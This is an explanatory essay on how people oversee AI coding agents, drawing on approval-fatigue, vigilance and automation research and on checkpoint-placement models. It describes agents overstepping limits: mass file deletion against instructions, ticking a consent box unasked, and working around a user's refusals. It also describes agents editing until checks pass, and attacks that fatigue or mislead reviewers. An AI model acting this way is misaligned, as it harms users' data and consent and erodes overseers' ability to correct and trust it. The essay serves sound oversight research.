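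This evidence is weaker than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. The model that did the grading may have misjudged what users wanted. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so without the flagging rates it can't show which mode causes more harm overall. If, hypothetically, there were 10,000 sessions in each mode and the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions but 300 auto mode sessions, the same percentages would mean about six harmful manual sessions and seven harmful auto mode sessions.

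### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny when a person has to approve many actions, most of them harmless. Security researchers studied the same problem long before agents existed, and their results are more encouraging than one might expect from the 13.6%.

Akhawe and Felt recorded over 25 million security warnings in the Chrome and Firefox browsers in 2013. How often people ignored a warning depended heavily on which one it was:

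| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site contains malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site imitates another to steal passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Browser can't verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Warnings about malicious software and stolen passwords were almost always correct, and most people heeded them. Warnings about a site's identity often came from a harmless mistake by its operator. Firefox let users save an exception, whereas Chrome showed the identity warning on every visit, which may have trained people to dismiss it. The browsers differed in other ways too, so repetition can't explain all of the gap between 33% and 70%.

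A clearer sign of fatigue comes from within Chrome, where people clicked through the most common kind of identity warning 81.8% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the rarer warning about an expired certificate. They also dismissed the common warning faster, half of them in less than about two seconds.

Habits also carry over from one kind of prompt to another. *Trained to accept?* (2010) describes an experiment that showed versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. It reports that the more the dialog looked like a software license agreement, the more readily people accepted it without thinking. That could help explain why Anthropic's testers did badly even early in their sessions, since they had probably already spent years clicking "OK".

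People also miss dangers because dangers are rare. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags that contained a target from 50% to 1% made people four times as likely to miss a target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects and conclude sooner that nothing is there. A permission prompt usually shows one command, so reviewers have less to search through, but they could be just as quick to conclude that nothing is wrong.

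Trained specialists also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 X-rays with breast cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 images in a session where half showed cancer. The hospital's specialists missed a much higher share of the cancers during normal work than the six radiologists did in the later session.

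*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews seven attempts to help people detect rare targets, including slowing them down and having them work in pairs. The only one that improved detection mixed in bursts of frequent targets and told people whether they had answered correctly, but it also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* also describes the low-prevalence effect as stubborn.

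All this means that asking more often can give less protection. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the argument with a model of reviewers who tire, though without testing any people. Anthropic's rates allow a rough version of the calculation. Suppose a person catches 17% of dangerous actions during their first 50 prompts and 5% after that:

1. A harness asks about all 300 actions in a session, and a dangerous one is equally likely to come anywhere. The person catches (50 × 17% + 250 × 5%) ÷ 300, or 7%.
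2. Another harness asks about only ten actions, chosen so that they include half of the dangerous ones. The person catches 17% of that half, or 8.5% of the total.

The second harness does slightly better even though it never shows the person half of the dangerous actions. Both results are poor, so asking people less often doesn't solve the problem when they catch so few dangerous actions.

An attacker could also cause fatigue on purpose. The Singapore Consensus cites work by Google DeepMind on possible attacks that wear reviewers down or show them a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action.

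### How programmers say they decide

Programmers' accounts of their own approvals fit much of this research. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after enough similar requests. Another, with three hours left to deliver some work, described reading nothing and shipping the code once it passed a test.

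Respondents pay more attention when a request looks risky. About 77% said they check more closely when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it full administrative control of a computer, but only 23.4% would never allow deletion.

Those limits may be weaker than they sound. Nearly everyone (98.1%) was more willing to grant read-only access, but read-only access to a whole folder can expose a password file inside it, and the person may never see a request that mentions sensitive data.

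Refusing a request can also achieve less than the person expects. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex while debugging. The agent eventually stopped asking and tried a different approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users specify whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach.

These answers are self-reported, and the researchers recruited the volunteers partly through their own contacts and social media. People tend to overrate their own diligence, so the share who read carefully is probably below 47.7%. The answers are more useful as a guide to what makes people pay attention.

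### Rare, high-stakes actions

Approval is most likely to work when requests are rare, a mistake would be serious, and the person asked knows the system. Anthropic advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, even with auto mode as the default.

A person with the right background can know things a reviewer can't. Most of the misses Anthropic examined in March came from wrongly inferring that the user had agreed to something, and users know what they agreed to. The experiment with 1,053 testers gave people no such advantage, because the commands were clearly dangerous and the project wasn't theirs. At PocketOS, Crane wouldn't have needed to understand Railway's API to ask why an agent working in staging wanted to delete a volume, as long as the prompt made the deletion clear.

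The results for browser warnings and plans also suggest that people respond well to some requests. But the radiologists missed more cancers when cancers were rare, even though they were experts doing their own jobs and patients' lives were at stake.

Fatigue grows with the number of requests, whereas the effect in the X-ray study comes from the small share that contain a danger. An engineer asked to approve 200 production changes a year won't get tired of the requests, but if only one of the 200 is dangerous, they have good reason to expect the next change to be fine. Asking less often solves both problems only if the remaining requests are much more likely to be dangerous, as with the browser warnings that were nearly always right. A company therefore needs a good way to choose which changes require approval, separate from any effort to help engineers review them well.

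A company can at least measure how well its approvers catch errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the person notices, which is essentially what Anthropic did to its testers. A useful measurement takes many planted errors. Someone who catches 90% of errors has about a 5% chance of catching 29 in a row, so an approver would have to catch 29 without a miss for the company to be reasonably confident that they catch more than 90%. For an engineer who sees 200 requests a year, that is more than one planted error in every seven requests, which is enough to change how alert they are.

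The same paper recommends that approvers have the expertise to judge the work and not benefit from it themselves. These aims often conflict, because the person who best knows what an agent should be doing is usually the one waiting for it to finish, and may be under the same deadline pressure as the interviewee who read nothing. In a large company, a colleague who works on the same system could approve instead, but a programmer working alone doesn't have that option.

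For a few actions, a person can carry out the action instead of approving it. When an agent asks to delete something, one practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed asks it why and, if the reason is good, prefers to do the deletion personally. The agent then never needs permission to delete anything, and the person has to work out what to delete instead of clicking a button. This takes longer than approving a request, so it is practical only for infrequent actions.

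## Supervising running agents and reviewing finished work

A person who doesn't approve every action can still watch the agent work or check the finished result. Both arrangements let the agent keep going and rely on the person to find mistakes that nobody has pointed out.

Supervising a running agent puts a person on the loop. That person has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do, and act, all before the agent does serious harm.

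### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

That time can be very short. On September 25, 2026, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported a developer's claim that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The claim came from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, and the later press accounts are all based on it.

The project was software for analyzing historical stock-options data. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had told the agent to copy the files it needed, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The first ten of eleven repair jobs went well. The last was to rebuild a test copy of the project, which contained 614 Windows junctions, folders that point to another place on the disk. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that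 the agent mistook them for ordinary folders and followed them into the live files. It deleted about 55,550 files, of which only about 7,300 should have been deleted, and told the developer afterward that it had broken something. The project's git history could not restore the lost files, because git still listed thousands of file names but had lost their contents.

Suppose the developer had been watching the screen. At an even pace, the agent was deleting about 470 live files a second while the developer went through the four steps:

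1. **Notice.** Deleting files was part of the job, so the sight of deletions was no cause for alarm. The warning signs were where the files were and how long the deletion went on.
2. **Understand.** The developer had to realize that folders inside the test copy led out of it.
3. **Decide.** This was the easy part, since a half-cleared test copy does little harm.
4. **Act.** The developer had to stop the agent, and also any delete command it had already started.

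Someone who managed all this in 30 seconds would still have lost about 14,000 files.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) considered failures like this in industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation*. She wrote that if a failure develops within a few seconds and without warning, the plant needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that if no such response is possible and the consequences would be unacceptable, the plant should not be built. For the deleted files, the equivalent would have been a sandbox that checked each file's actual location, or a backup that the agent could not access. Reddit users criticized the developer for having no remote backup.

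### Watching a system that usually works

Many mistakes unfold slowly enough for a person to step in if they are paying attention. Bainbridge's paper explains why people often aren't. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails, and both jobs are harder than they look.

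Earlier vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on something for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that people cannot do the job of watching for rare faults, so alarms have to do it, though somebody then has to notice when an alarm stops working. Plant managers had tried to keep operators attentive by making them write down instrument readings, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

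Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well people monitor an automatic system while doing other work. Forty people used a simple flight simulator over four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The system's reliability either stayed constant, at a high or low level, or switched between the two levels every ten minutes.

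After about 20 minutes, people who monitored an automatic system while doing other tasks were much worse at detecting its failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency. But when monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very well whether the system's reliability was constant or varied.

People usually hand work to an agent so they can do something else, which makes their situation more like that of the people who were also flying the plane. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users for *Looks Fine to Me*, and one described scrolling through YouTube while Codex worked in the background.

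A company could therefore get better results from a supervisor who only supervises. But the experiment doesn't show how long the improvement would last, because its participants worked in half-hour sessions with failures to find, whereas an agent's supervisor might wait weeks for a dangerous action.

The benefit of changing reliability is also hard to apply to agents. They do well on one task and badly on the next, which ought to keep people alert, but only if people see the failures, and many of an agent's mistakes look like success.

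### Taking over when automation fails

Noticing a failure helps little if the supervisor doesn't know what to do next. Bainbridge described two ways automation makes people worse at taking over.

One problem is that skills fade without practice. An experienced plant operator changes a setting with a few smooth adjustments, while someone out of practice overshoots and then can't tell whether the plant or their own correction caused the problem. Operators take over only when something has gone wrong, which is when the job demands more skill than usual. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, and people who have only learned it in a classroom never properly acquire it. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would not have.

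The other is that people lose track of the current situation. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system has no such preparation.

Even monitoring takes skill. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates Bainbridge's point that unskilled supervisors would not know what they were looking at or what to look for.

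The out-of-the-loop problem is this loss of awareness and skill, which makes people slow to take over from automation. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested it in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends choices, until the program failed. Their level of control ranged from making every decision themselves to leaving everything to the program.

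People who had relied on the automation took longer to make decisions after it failed, and they also had a poorer grasp of the situation. They had taken in the basic facts but understood less of what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had gone from actively working things out to passively receiving them. People who kept more control over the decisions lost less understanding.

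*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014), a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, found that with more automation, people and machines together did better at routine work, and people's workload tended to fall. But when the automation failed, performance was worse with more automation, and people were less aware of what was going on. These harms were most likely to appear when a system moved from analyzing information to choosing what to do. Onnasch and colleagues summarized the experiments by statistical significance, so this is better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size.

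AI agents are well past that boundary because they both choose actions and carry them out. An agent that only laid out the options would keep the person more involved, but the person would have to do most of the work they wanted to hand over.

### From cockpits and control rooms to software agents

Some of these findings carry over easily. People check a system less when it keeps succeeding. One AI user whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another said their coding skills were getting rusty because they generated everything with AI.

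One of the ironies Bainbridge described in 1983 may apply more strongly to agents than to the machines of that time. A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its work. The computer can decide faster and take more factors into account, so the operator can judge only whether its decisions seem acceptable. If the operator disagrees with the computer, it isn't clear which decision is right. A programmer supervising an agent that writes better code than they do is in the same position.

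Other findings apply less well to software agents. An aircraft can't stop in midair while the pilot works out what is wrong, but an agent can usually pause between actions with little loss. The supervisor can stop it first and understand the problem afterward, so two of the four steps no longer have to be done under time pressure. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever shutting down is simple and causes little loss. That is true of much agent work, though not of an agent halfway through moving a live database.

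The supervisor of a software agent mainly needs to keep up their knowledge, because the job doesn't require a pilot's steady hand. They also have more to read than a control room operator. A control room can display a temperature next to its target, but no gauge shows that an agent has chosen the wrong branch. Better traces and summaries can help, but the supervisor still has to know what the task required.

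Pilots and plant operators also get formal training and can practice handling failures in simulators, but most people who supervise agents have never practiced handling one. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

The exact figures from the older experiments, such as the 20 minutes before complacency appeared, depend on the laboratory tasks and failure rates, so they shouldn't serve as limits for supervising agents.

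### What Claude Code's users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervised Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026, when the product still asked for approval by default. The paper measured interruptions per turn. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
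|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent ran with full auto-approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. In its view, new users have little reason to interrupt because they approve each action, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something needs correcting. But The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

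Users' reasons for interrupting help decide between these readings. The most common reason, given for 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% the user already had enough help, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed their mind about what they wanted. Experienced users evidently watch at least some of the time, but much of what they correct has little to do with danger.

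The study also can't show how many problems users missed. Anthropic's later experiment on approvals showed every tester a dangerous command, but nobody ran a similar test on people supervising a running agent. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges.

Most turns were too short for supervision to matter much, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest turns are more relevant to the research on vigilance. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. In early January, a user watching one of these turns from start to finish would have passed Bainbridge's half-hour limit.

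#### When the agent stops to ask

Claude Code also stopped by itself. On the most complex tasks it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic gives these as the most common reasons why the agent stopped:

- to offer a choice between approaches (35%)
- to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%)
- to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%)
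- to ask for missing credentials or access (12%)
- to get approval or confirmation before acting (11%)

When an agent asks a question, the person no longer has to notice the problem, which is the hardest step. This works only when the agent recognizes that it is unsure, and the agent that followed the Windows junctions apparently had no doubt about what it was deleting. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

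#### Agents outside Claude Code

Anthropic also looked at 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' own agents. People appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, perhaps because nobody can approve every step of a very long task. About 8,000 of the calls (0.8%) appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when there was none, so the true rates of human involvement are probably lower.

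Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, and should instead ask whether people are "in a position to effectively monitor and intervene". The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but its argument against routine approval is sound, given how few dangerous commands its testers refused. However, the automation research suggests that people in a good position to intervene, with a clear screen and a stop button, may still not notice that they need to.

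### Oversight that starts before the agent does

Developers do more than watch and interrupt. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight work:

- **Control in advance.** The developer configures the agent before giving it a task.
- **Planning together.** The developer and the agent agree on an approach.
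- **Monitoring in real time.** The developer follows the work and steps in.
- **Review afterward.** The developer checks what the agent produced.

The first two take place before the agent changes anything, so they don't depend on anyone spotting a mistake in time. The classic automation experiments mostly measured how well people performed once the automation was running, so they may understate what a good supervisor contributes. A supervisor who has told the agent exactly which folder it may change has less to watch for.

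The developers wanted oversight to be efficient and did not expect it to be perfect. Some found the agent's code hard to review and treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. Doing so saves a great deal of time, but it means relying on the tests instead of human review to catch errors.

Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, who deliberately chose frequent users. Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that less experienced people probably face worse versions of the same difficulties. The interviews can't show how common each practice is.

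### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Some failures are hard to see by design. *Dark patterns* are website features that steer visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box or a fee that appears only at the end. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 dark patterns on agents that operate a web browser, on people, and on people supervising an agent.

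In one test, a user asked an agent running on GPT-4o to subscribe to a content creator. The page had a confusingly worded box about personalized advertising. The agent treated agreement as a requirement for subscribing and ticked the box without asking the user. Agents often failed to recognize such tricks, and even when their reasoning mentioned one, they tended to prioritize finishing the task.

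People fell for the tricks for different reasons than the agents did, mostly mental shortcuts and the habit of clicking through. This difference should make a person a useful second layer. When participants could watch the agent, override it and let it resume, the agents avoided more of the tricks.

They still fell for some of them. Supervisors concentrated on a narrow part of what was happening, and following the agent as well as the page added to their mental workload. The interface also limited how they could intervene.

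The agents in this study ran on models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the rate at which they fell for tricks is out of date. People's difficulty dividing their attention has probably changed less.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Supervising one agent already divides a person's attention, and many people now run several at once. Researchers who study people controlling groups of robots call the number one person can handle *fan-out*, and estimate it with a simple formula:

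number of agents = (unattended time ÷ attention time) + 1

Unattended time is how long an agent can work well without help. Attention time is how long a person needs to spend on it before leaving it alone again. If each agent can run for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, one person can supervise 10 ÷ 2 + 1 = 6 agents. While the first agent works alone, the person can spend 2 minutes with each of the other five, then return to the first just as it needs help.

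Six is the most the person could handle if everything went perfectly. They would be busy every minute, with no breaks and no other work. Longer reviews reduce the number quickly:

| Unattended time | Attention time | Number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 6 |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 3 |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 2 |

Attention time also includes the time it takes to remember what the agent was doing. The operators Bainbridge described took at least a quarter of an hour to get a feel for one plant. If a programmer needs only three minutes to recall an agent's task before a two-minute review, the attention time is five minutes and the limit falls from six agents to three.

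The formula assumes, too, that agents need help one after another. If all six stop at once, the last waits ten minutes while the person deals with the other five. Less extreme cases also cause delays. Suppose the six agents need help at random times, and that both the 10 minutes and the 2 minutes are averages that vary widely (exponentially distributed, in the usual queueing model). Then:

1. The person is busy about 81% of the time, so they appear to have some slack.
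2. An agent that needs help still waits almost three minutes on average before the person gets to it.
3. About four agents are working at any moment, compared with five if the timing were perfect.

A paused agent only loses time while it waits for a person, but one that continues in the wrong direction can do harm until the person checks on it. The deletion of 48,218 files, for example, took less time than a person's two-minute visit to another agent.

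Fan-out also doesn't measure how well a person supervises their agents, because they can always supervise more agents by looking at each one less carefully.

### Reviewing finished work

A person who reviews an agent's work after it has finished can inspect the result without time pressure. The review comes too late to prevent harm the agent caused while running, but it may catch a mistake in code or a document before anyone uses it.

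*Looks Fine to Me*, published in October 2026, measured how well people do this. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python six short tasks each. In every task, a coding agent wrote one function, and the participant could read, test and edit the code or question the agent before submitting it. The code first had to pass automatic checks, but the instructions warned that these covered only basic functionality.

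Each participant got two correct functions, two with an obvious defect that made the checks fail, and two with a silent defect that passed the checks. The researchers had usable results for 71 of the 72 silent defects. Participants fixed 28 of those 71, or 39%.

#### Where the reviews went wrong

One task was to add up a customer's charges, accounting for refunds and cancellations. The agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, and testing a cancelled charge would not. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero.

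Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each review got:

| What the participant did | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Added only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

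In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the required checks. The largest group of failures came from people who checked without asking what specifically could be wrong. Some only asked the agent to check its own code, which adds little independent protection.

Participants seldom knew that they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost as high for missed defects as for fixed ones. A company therefore learns very little from a reviewer saying they are sure.

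Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was somewhat more useful, but only for comparing the same person's work across tasks. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking almost one point higher on a five-point scale for the task in which they caught the defect.

#### Skill and time

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These rates are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern fits Bainbridge's point that monitoring needs skill. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

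Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, but careful review is still slow. If agents run unattended for ten minutes and each result takes 10.8 minutes of attention, the fan-out formula gives 1.9 agents.

Bainbridge cites an experiment by Ephrath in which adding a computer aid made performance worse, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer was extra work. Something similar can happen with agents when a proper review takes about as long as doing the task.

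It is also hard to tell from outside whether someone is reviewing carefully. Participants who fixed a defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who didn't, probably because they were reading and thinking. A company that measured oversight by clicks and keystrokes could reward the less careful reviewers. Eye movements and heart measurements weren't reliable signs of careful review either.

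#### After a visible failure

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came right after a task with an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. A visible failure seems to make people more suspicious, and a single success seems to be enough to reassure them.

The samples are too small to be sure. Only six people had a correct task in between. If the tasks are independent, the true rate behind the 9% could be as high as about 41%, and the true rate behind the 50% as low as about 29%. Participants also did about equally well overall on silent defects before and after their first obvious failure, at 39% and 40%. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. It fits the older research on complacency and the case of the deleted stock-options files, which came after ten jobs had gone well.

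A company might add failures on purpose to try to keep people alert. Bainbridge rejected a similar idea for control rooms because operators would stop trusting a computer that failed more often.

Bainbridge preferred automatic systems that "fail obviously", because automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond anyone's control. A coding agent can do something similar when it keeps editing until the checks pass, since the user then sees passing checks whether or not the code does what they asked for.

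#### What improved the reviews

Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half of the study and 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them how their first three solutions had done. They were no more likely to do extra checking, at about 91% in both halves. But they recognized the defect in 54% of cases, up from 31%, and there were signs that their checks had become more relevant.

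Feedback may have taught participants what to look for, although practice could explain part of the gain. One participant suspected a trap after learning of a failure, which a person at work would have less reason to do. But the study probably also made people less careful than they would be at work, because the tasks were short and nothing depended on them. One participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been high. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in one task and 8% in another, so the overall figure of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

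In the most common failure, reviewers checked the work in a general way but never checked the relevant requirement. A fairly direct remedy, which the study didn't test, could be for reviewers to read the original request before looking at the agent's work and write down a few cases that a correct result must handle, with the expected answer for each. For the billing task, one case would be a charge followed by a full refund.

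## Deciding which steps need a person

Careful review takes time, and people check less carefully the more they have to check. Nobody can give full attention to every step of a task with hundreds of tool calls, so whoever sets up an agent has to decide which steps a person will review closely.

### Four stages of work

Designers of aircraft and control rooms faced this choice long before AI agents existed. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split work into four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. For the request to "clean up old branches", some of the options are:

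| Stage | Little automation | Some automation | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather | The person looks up the branches | The agent lists branches where the person tells it to look | The agent lists every branch it can reach |
| Analyze | The person works out which are unused | The agent sorts them by date of last change | The agent labels some as unused |
| Decide | The person picks which to delete | The agent proposes a list for the person to edit | The agent picks |
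| Act | The person types the command | The agent deletes once the person approves | The agent deletes immediately |

The three researchers used a ten-level scale for the deciding stage. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto it before going ahead. At level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the person. The person moves from in the loop to on the loop between levels 5 and 6.

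To choose a level of automation, a designer would first consider how it affects people, including their workload, awareness of what is going on, complacency and skills, and then how reliable it is and how harmful a bad outcome would be. On this basis, the researchers were more willing to automate information gathering and analysis than decisions in high-risk work. The experiments that Onnasch and colleagues later reviewed support that caution.

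Software agents can make the stages hard to separate. An agent may write one short script that finds and deletes every branch untouched for six months, so a person has no chance to step in between the stages. To give them that chance, the harness would have to block the combined script and make the agent list the branches before it can delete any.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes the same choice from the user's side, with five roles in order of increasing autonomy for the agent:

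| User's role | What the agent does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps when asked | Plans and directs the work |
| Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Shares the tasks and can take over the agent's |
| Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice | Gives preferences and feedback |
| Approver | Works alone until it is stuck or reaches a consequential action | Supplies what is missing, or says yes or no |
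| Observer | Works entirely alone | Watches, and can only shut it down |

The essay's main argument is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before each action, and can let a weak one run alone on a simple, well-defined job.

Consulting and approving make different demands on a person. An agent writing a research report would ask a consultant what the report should contain, whereas it would choose a format itself and ask an approver to confirm it. The consultant has to think about what they want before answering, but the approver can click "yes" without thinking. The essay lists this kind of rubber-stamping as an unsolved problem.

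The essay also proposes that an independent body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. To find that level, testers would have the agent attempt a set of tasks without help, then add user involvement until it succeeds often enough. But this test measures how much help the agent needs to finish its work, which can differ from how much oversight it needs to be safe. An agent might complete every test task alone and still delete the wrong data once in a thousand runs.

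### Why tasks can't simply be shared out

Sidney Dekker and David Woods (2002) argued that giving part of a job to a machine changes what people have to do and creates new strengths and weaknesses in them. They therefore objected to dividing tasks by listing what people do well and what machines do well, an approach that both schemes could suggest. They mocked such lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at" in the title of their paper, *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*

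If the agent gathers and analyzes the information and the person only decides, the person is choosing from the agent's list, even though they appear to control the most important stage. For example, if the agent has labeled a colleague's branch as unused, the person may have no way to tell, because they didn't do the search that would have shown whose it was. The out-of-the-loop problem is a slower version of the same effect.

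Agents also respond to what people do. One programmer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues kept refusing an agent's requests, and the agent tried another approach, so the refusals changed what the programmer had to supervise.

The objection is strong against a fixed division of tasks, but weaker against Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, whose main test of a design was its effect on people. Their four stages are still useful for describing a system. A designer then has to watch people use the system to find out whether they can do the part left to them.

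### A model for placing checkpoints

A checkpoint is a planned point in a task where the agent pauses for a person to check its work. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) calculated where to put checkpoints to minimize the time a task takes.

They began by watching eight people use commercial agents on five tasks each. People usually went through the same four activities, and the model gives each one a cost in time:

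- **Confirming:** the person checks whether the result so far is right.
- **Diagnosing:** if it is wrong, they go through the steps since the last checkpoint, in order, until they find the first mistake.
- **Correcting:** they tell the agent how to fix it.
- **Redoing:** the agent repeats the work from the faulty step onward.

More frequent checkpoints give people more steps to confirm, but leave them less to diagnose and redo when something goes wrong, because a mistake spoils every later step until someone corrects it.

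Suppose the person has confirmed everything up to step *i*, and the next checkpoint comes after step *j*. The expected time still to come is

T(i, j) = confirm + P(i, j) × V(j) + Σ F(i, m) × [diagnose + correct + redo + V(m − 1)]

P(i, j) is the chance that steps *i* + 1 to *j* all succeed. F(i, m) is the chance that the first mistake comes at step *m*, and the sum runs over *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. Diagnosing covers steps *i* + 1 to *m*, and redoing covers steps *m* to *j*. V(i) is the smallest value of T(i, j) over the possible next checkpoints *j*, and V is zero once the person has confirmed the last step. The formula leaves out the agent's first attempt at each step, which takes the same time wherever the checkpoints are.

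#### A five-step example

Zhou and colleagues give an example in which the five steps succeed with probabilities 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming costs one unit of time, and so does diagnosing or redoing a single step. Correcting drops out, because someone has to correct every mistake whatever the schedule. The solution works backward from the end:

1. **Step 4 confirmed.** Only the final check is left. It costs 1, and there is a 15% chance of also having to diagnose and redo step 5 and then check again. So V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V(4)), which gives V(4) = 1.3 ÷ 0.85 = 1.53.
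2. **Step 3 confirmed.** Checking after step 4 would take 3.06 units in total, and waiting until step 5 takes 2.39. Waiting is better.
3. **Step 2 confirmed.** Checking next after step 3, 4 or 5 takes 3.72, 3.55 or 3.22 units. Waiting until the end is best again.
4. **Step 1 confirmed.** The best next check comes after step 3, at 5.48 units, barely ahead of a check after step 2, at 5.50.
5. **Nothing confirmed.** A first check after step 1, 2 or 3 leads to totals of 7.77, 7.51 or 8.00 units, and later ones take longer still. The best first check comes after step 2.

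If nothing goes wrong, the person therefore checks twice, after steps 2 and 5:

| Schedule | Expected time |
|---|---|
| Check after every step | 8.96 |
| Check only at the end | 9.68 |
| Check after steps 2 and 5 | 7.51 |

The first two steps are the least reliable, with only a 49% chance that both succeed, so they are worth checking before the agent builds on them. The last three have a 65% chance of all succeeding, and one check covers them.

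Zhou and colleagues describe a denser schedule for the same numbers, in which the person checks after steps 1, 2, 3 and 5. By their equation, that schedule would take 8.29 units, so the example and the equation don't seem to match.

#### The test with 48 people

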